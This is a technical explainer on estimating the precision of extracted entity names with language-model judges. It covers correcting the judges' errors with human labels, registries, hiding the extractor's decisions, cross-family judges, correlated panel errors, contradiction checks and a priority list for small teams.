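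### How many human labels a judge can save

The possible saving depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the truth. The squared correlation between the two is

ρ² = (s − f)²·a(1 − a) / [q(1 − q)].

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gives a variance formula for estimating accuracy and the judge's error rates together, a method that is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. With unlimited judge verdicts, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the human labels. The evaluator can therefore reach the same precision with up to a fraction ρ² fewer human labels. If 80% of the extracted names are correct, a judge that accepts 95% of correct names (s = 0.95) and 10% of incorrect ones (f = 0.10) can save up to 67% of the labels. If the judge accepts 60% of incorrect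 names (f = 0.60), it can save at most 19%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can save more than half of the human labels. The formula above gives the same limit for names if "no more accurate" means that the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the extractor's names are. Suppose more than half of the names are correct and the judge accepts correct names more readily than wrong ones. The most informative judge meeting this condition then makes all its mistakes by rejecting correct names. Its ρ² is 1 − 1/(2a), which is always below one half and is 0.375 for an extractor with a precision of 80%.

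The condition is about accuracy at judging, not general ability. A matcher with a good gold list has an easier task than the extractor, so even a weaker model may exceed the limit. But a judge that is more accurate than the extractor doesn't necessarily save many labels. Extractor A's judge judges 84% of the names correctly, while A's precision is 80%, and it saves at most 19% of the labels.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator needs an even better judge to be more precise than using the same human labels directly. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions for this, again assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong names, it must judge at least 89% of them correctly when the extractor's precision is 80%, and about 96% when the precision is 95%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, met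 the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Matching names against a gold list may be easier than predicting people's preferences, but an evaluator would need to measure the judge's error rates to know whether it is accurate enough.

### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

When labels are scarce, the measured error rates can be far from the real ones. Shen and colleagues limit this problem by keeping the rates within plausible bounds. Let n₁₁ and n₁₀ be the numbers of correct names that the judge accepted and rejected in the labelled sample, and n₀₁ and n₀₀ the same for wrong names. Among the names without human labels, the judge accepts N₁ and rejects N₀. The method chooses a, s and f to maximise

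n₁₁ log(a·s) + n₁₀ log(a(1 − s)) + n₀₁ log((1 − a)f) + n₀₀ log((1 − a)(1 − f)) + N₁ log q + N₀ log(1 − q),

where q = a·s + (1 − a)·f, and s and f have to stay within their bounds. (Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate, 1 − a, but the calculation is equivalent.)

The bounds are 75% credible intervals, which contain the true rate with 75% probability given the labels and a neutral starting assumption. If people find 40 wrong names and the judge accepted 24 of them, f has to lie between about 0.51 and 0.68. Even if everything else is right, the bounds for s and f will both contain the true rates only about 56% of the time. Shen and colleagues accept the resulting small bias to reduce random variation. On data sets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, using the bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly as much as 10% more labels would. A version with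 separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

If the judge and the model under evaluation make some of the same errors, whether the bounds hold depends on where the labels come from. Shen and colleagues label outputs of the model under evaluation, so the measured f already includes any shared errors. Bounds taken from another extractor, or from the judge's general reputation, don't account for them. Shen and colleagues prove that if the fixed error rates are wrong, the estimate remains biased no matter how much data the evaluator collects.

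For example, suppose an evaluator has 200 human labels on extractor A's names, showing 80% precision, and 1,000 further verdicts from the judge, but fixes s at 0.95 and f at 0.10 because those were the rates for B. The likelihood method then puts A's precision at almost 89%, slightly above the uncorrected 88%, because the more numerous judge verdicts outweigh the human labels. In the labelled sample, the judge accepted 24 of the 40 wrong names, whereas a rate of 0.10 predicts about four. Comparing the bounds with these counts before using them would show that B's rates don't apply to A.

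## Designs that make the judge less dependent on the extractor

Changes to the design can help a judge catch more of the extractor's mistakes, by checking some names without a model, giving the judge better evidence or hiding cues that could sway it. Correcting the judge's score with human labels removes bias from the score but doesn't make the judge better at catching mistakes.

### Settling names before asking a model

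A registry gives each entity a fixed identifier, such as a company number, so an extracted name can be compared with a gold name by checking whether they resolve to the same identifier. Delta Air Lines and Delta Holdings have different company numbers, so they don't match even if a model would confuse them. For names the registry covers, errors shared by the extractor and the judge therefore don't affect the score, as long as no model assigned the identifiers.

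FIRME, Zhang and colleagues' investor-records system, checks the identifier first, then the standardised name, then a list of stored aliases, and uses a language model only for names that are still unmatched. When the model accepts a match, FIRME stores the new alias. On investor calls processed with Claude Opus 4.6, the system attached 77.5% of recurring observations to the right earlier record, compared with 52.5% for a version that kept the registry but stored no aliases. It also used 40% fewer tokens for model matching.

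However, a stored alias preserves a model's verdict, right or wrong. If the model wrongly matches "Delta" to the airline once, the software will repeat the mistake without consulting the model again. An alias table used for evaluation should therefore contain only aliases that people or official registers have supplied.

Identifiers also work better as a fixed rule than as one feature among many. Smith and colleagues explain that the rule-based matcher that scored two different men named Khalid Mehmood at 0.98 treats identifier overlap as one of 18 features. Agreement on the other features can therefore outweigh a conflict between identity numbers.

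Showing a model more known records of an entity can make it too lenient. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) gave six models between one and 16 verified records of a company and asked whether a new record belonged to it, using French company numbers as the ground truth. With more records, the models accepted new ones more readily but were hardly any better at telling the company's records from those of similar companies. An evaluator who shows the model every known alias may therefore apply a looser standard to famous entities, which tend to have the most aliases.

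A registry helps least with short names. "Robert Smith" resolves to many people, and choosing among them requires the document.

### Giving the judge the document

A judge given only two names has to rely on what it learned in training, which the extractor may have learned too. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how much a reference text helps. Three small models checked 300 true claims and 300 false ones, each made false by replacing a name with a plausible alternative. Without a reference, all three models accepted the same false claim 18 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For example, if each model accepted 15% of the false claims, independent errors would lead all three to accept the same claim about 0.3% of the time, and 18 times that rate is about 6%.

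With a trusted reference, the three models never unanimously accepted a false claim. References found by keyword search still reduced false acceptances, but the models also accepted fewer true claims.

Zhou and Lin call the trusted-reference test a best case. In extraction, the document may say only "Delta", and the extractor may have already chosen the wrong company from it. Showing the judge the document should help most when the judge lacks information, as with "Bob Smith", and least when both models misread the same passage.

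The judge should also quote the passage that identifies the entity, so that software can check that the quotation appears in the source. In FIRME's extraction step, between 3.3% and 7.4% of relationships failed a similar check, because the quotation was not in the source or the name was not in the quotation. The entity can still be wrong when the quotation is genuine. On company earnings calls, GPT-5.4-mini failed the evidence check in 5.9% of cases, but Gemini judged 22.2% of its standardised names to be wrong.

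Zhou and Lin also tested a design that needs fewer reference checks, in which the judges consult the reference only for claims they have already accepted. This second check can only overturn acceptances, so it can't add false ones. A name matcher could do the same by rechecking accepted pairs against the document, although any alias it had wrongly rejected would stay rejected.

### Hiding what the extractor decided

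A judge that sees the extractor's decision may repeat it, as GPT-4.1 did with some of the earlier message labels. Hiding the decision has no downside, and neither does hiding the extractor's name, which can shift scores, or its explanation, which gives the judge reasons to agree.

The judge may still infer that the extractor returned a name if every name it sees comes from the extractor. Mixing in similar names that the extractor did not return removes this cue. It also tests whether the judge accepts the extractor's wrong names more often than equally difficult wrong names from elsewhere.

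None of this prevents shared errors, such as taking "Delta" to mean the airline.

### Allowing doubt and limiting matches

A judge that must answer yes or no will guess when the evidence is weak, and its guess may follow the same association that misled the extractor. Allowing an "ambiguous" verdict gives the judge an alternative to guessing, but the evaluator should count these verdicts separately. Suppose a judge accepts 80 of 100 names, rejects 10 and calls 10 ambiguous. Precision is 80% if the ambiguous names are all wrong and 90% if they are all right. Dropping them gives 88.9%, which readers could mistake for the precision on all 100 names, although it covers only the easier 90.

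The option is useful only if the judge uses it, and the judge in *Return or Revise?* almost never used it. People can often settle such cases. In the FIRME audit, discussion and a third annotator resolved every observation that the first two annotators had disagreed about or found unclear.

One-to-one pairing limits how much a lenient judge can inflate the score. If the judge has to return the gold name it matched, and each gold name can be matched only once, ten variants of one person's name can earn credit only once. The rule doesn't make the judge's errors any more independent of the extractor's, and the judge can still match an extracted Smith to a different Smith on the gold list.

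### Using a judge from another family

A judge from another model family avoids direct self-preference and may share fewer errors with the extractor. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a useful test in *DoGMaTiQ*, although they grade long reports rather than extracted names. Their software writes questions and answers from source documents, and a separate judge checks how many of the answers each report contains. They ran the software with Claude and with Llama on 59 competition entries. Ten of these entries used Llama with CRUCIBLE, the report writer described earlier.

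The ten entries' scores were highly inflated when Llama wrote the questions, but not when Claude did. Kendall's tau with the ranking from human-written questions was 0.734 for Claude's questions and 0.319 for Llama's. Li and colleagues attribute the better result with Claude to the combination of a different model family and questions drawn from documents. Llama's questions were also drawn from documents, so using documents was evidently not enough by itself.

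The comparison does not isolate the effect of changing model family, because Claude may write better questions. On a subset with one entry per team, which probably contained few of the ten, Claude still led by 0.748 to 0.485. But the two versions tied at 0.505 when compared with a ranking in which people wrote the questions and graded the reports. There, Claude was clearly ahead only on a measure that gives the top entries more weight, by 0.383 to 0.287. The inflation for the ten entries is therefore better established than any general advantage of the Claude version.

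The safeguard also depends on the extractor. Li and colleagues expect that if CRUCIBLE ran on Claude, the Claude version would inflate its scores instead.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families it tested favoured their own family's answers, which supports choosing a judge from outside the extractor's family. It relates much of this preference to the probability the judge assigns to the text. For names, this may be a problem even with a judge from another family, because any model is likely to assign a higher probability to the more famous of two companies.

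### Why panels help less than their size suggests

A majority vote removes errors that judges make separately but keeps those that most of them share. Extractor A's judge accepted 60% of the extractor's wrong names, which would happen if it accepted every wrong name that came from a shared confusion (about 56% of all wrong names) and 10% of the rest. If three judges all behave this way and make their other errors independently, a majority will accept only 2.8% of the other wrong names, but still all of those from the shared confusion. The panel's false acceptance rate is therefore 57%, hardly better than one judge's 60%.

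For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a common approximation for the number of independent judges they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied this to judges choosing the better of two answers. They made ten judges by giving five small open models two prompts each. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. Strong models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did.

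The errors of strong and weak models were only weakly correlated, at about 0.07. Adding five open models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a second data set, about safety, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%. The effective number of independent judges is therefore a poor guide to a panel's accuracy.

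In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) compared a panel of nine models from seven families with its best member on four tasks. The first three concern what follows from a short text or what best explains it, and the fourth is choosing the better answer.

| Task | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
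| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced this to 1.9. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, though some of those errors may be reasonable readings, since the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people chose. The panel still beat the average judge, which was about 67.5% accurate on MNLI, so a panel is a sensible hedge for an evaluator who has no labels to identify the best judge.

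Even very different kinds of models can make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Language models grading the same essays and dialogues repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. Mistakes in the human labels could explain some of the shared errors, but probably not all.

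These studies did not test name matching, and a good gold list should reduce shared errors. Still, an evaluator should not treat a panel's votes as separate observations. In one comparison by Hossain and colleagues, treating them that way made the difference between two sets of answers look significant in up to 28% of resampled sets of 100 items where a test by item found no significant difference. Disagreement within a panel is useful for choosing names for people to check, as long as they also check some names on which every judge agrees.

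### Leaving out a judge's scores for its own model

When several models serve as both extractors and judges, the evaluator can exclude each judge's scores for its own extractions. Lederbauer and colleagues did this when they compared their four judges with human experts. Claude did best in both roles but was too expensive to run on 81,000 papers, so they used Qwen to extract and DeepSeek to judge. With this arrangement, no model scores its own extractions, but Qwen and DeepSeek could still share errors.

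Leaving out the scores that models give their own extractions can distort a ranking of extractors if some judges are stricter than others. Suppose three equally good extractors use different models, and each model also acts as a judge. The lenient judge gives every extraction 4.5, the middle one 3.5 and the strict one 2.5. Without self-scores, the lenient judge's extractor averages 3.0, the middle one's 3.5 and the strict one's 4.0. The evaluator needs to adjust for each judge's strictness, or compare extractors using only judges that scored all of them and don't share a model with any of them.

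### Finding contradictions between matches

If names A, B and C each refer to a single entity, and A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. A matcher that accepts the first two pairs but rejects the third has made at least one mistake. *Learning from unknown-unknowns* (Okayama, Ito and Morishima, 2026) uses these inconsistencies to choose which pairs people should label.

Their software finds the ten most similar records for each record, and GPT-4o-mini estimates the probability that each pair matches. Each triangle of three records then receives the score

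p(AB)·p(BC)·(1 − p(CA)) + p(BC)·p(CA)·(1 − p(AB)) + p(CA)·p(AB)·(1 − p(BC)).

Suppose the matcher gives "Bob Smith" and "Robert Smith" a probability of 0.9, "Robert Smith" and "Robert J. Smith" 0.8, but "Bob Smith" and "Robert J. Smith" only 0.1. The score is 0.648 + 0.008 + 0.018 = 0.674. If all three probabilities were 0.9, it would be 0.243. People label the pairs in the highest-scoring triangles and then fine-tune the model on those labels.

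The table shows F1 on separate test records after labelling the pairs from 100 triangles, which came to about 450 pairs, or 200 for Amazon–Walmart. The other two methods used the same number of labels. One labelled random pairs, and the other labelled the pairs with probabilities closest to 0.5.

| Data set | No fine-tuning | Random pairs | Uncertain pairs | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | 0.885 | 0.980 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
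| Library records | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Music | 0.968 | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.996 |
| Amazon–Walmart | 0.818 | 0.717 | 0.946 | 0.886 |
| WDC products | 0.610 | 0.542 | 0.630 | 0.682 |

On personal records, most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on any labels at all, and using triangles instead of uncertain pairs added less than half a point. Triangles had a clearer advantage on WDC products, a set chosen for its difficult cases. They did worse on Amazon–Walmart, because few records had a match and the training data contained only 20 inconsistent triangles. Most of these results come from a single run, so the small differences could be due to chance.

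A matcher that is consistently wrong passes the check. If it treats "Robert J. Smith", "Robert Smith Jr." and "Robert Smith" as the same man, all three pairs match and no contradiction appears. On the data sets where the model was accurate, most contradictions came from missed matches, whereas a judge that shares the extractor's errors mainly makes false matches.

A gold list makes the check more useful for finding false matches, because its entries are known to be different entities. If the matcher accepts "Robert Smith" for both Robert J. Smith and Robert Smith Jr., either one match is wrong or the name is ambiguous, and a person should read the document.

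### Reporting results that others can check

An evaluator can show how much a score depends on the judge by reporting a strict score, such as exact matching, beside a lenient one. For the five-name example, the range is 0% to 100%. Publishing each decision shows where the difference comes from:

| Extracted name | Exact matching | Cautious matcher | Lenient matcher | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
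| IBM | Reject | Accept | Accept | Company registry |
| Delta Air Lines | Reject | Reject | Accept | Company registry |
| Bob Smith | Reject | Reject | Accept | Document |
| Robert Smith | Reject | Reject | Accept | Document, then one-to-one pairing |
| Trade Ministry | Reject | Accept | Accept | List of government bodies |
| Precision | 0% | 40% | 100% | |

A company registry would accept IBM and reject Delta Air Lines, which narrows the range to 20–80%. A list of government bodies would accept Trade Ministry, which raises the lower end to 40%. The document shows that both Smiths are Robert J. Smith, and one-to-one pairing counts him only once, so the result is 60%.

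The true score may fall outside the range between the strict and lenient scores, because exact matching can accept a namesake and a lenient matcher can miss an alias. Two judges can also agree because they share an error, so similar scores from both are only weak evidence that the scores are right. It is still useful to report both scores, along with the full prompt, the model versions and every match decision, so that others can recheck disputed names or rescore the list with a different judge.

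### Priorities for a small team

For a team with about 300 human labels, a reasonable order is:

1. **Resolve identifiers and hide the extractor's decision.** These steps need no labels, and a registry settles some names without relying on a model at all.
2. **Give the judge the document.** Require a quotation and the matched gold name, allow "ambiguous", and enforce one-to-one pairing. About 50 labels are enough to find obvious faults in the prompt, but the team should not reuse them to measure accuracy.
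3. **Label a random sample of the extractor's output.** The other 250 labels should go here, spread over many documents, because they measure precision directly and support a statistical correction that includes shared errors. If precision is about 80%, the margin of error from these labels alone is about 5 points. With two extractors and 125 labels each, it is about 7 points for each and 10 for the difference, so a small lead would prove little.
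4. **Add one judge from another family.** It costs little, and its disagreements with the first judge show which names to read next. Labels chosen this way need weighting before they can contribute to an accuracy estimate.
5. **Check for contradictions if the list has many variants of each name.** The check against the gold list is cheap, but fine-tuning on triangles could use up the whole labelling budget.
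6. **Leave a large panel until last.** It multiplies the cost of judging, and the labels from the third step may already show that one judge is good enough.
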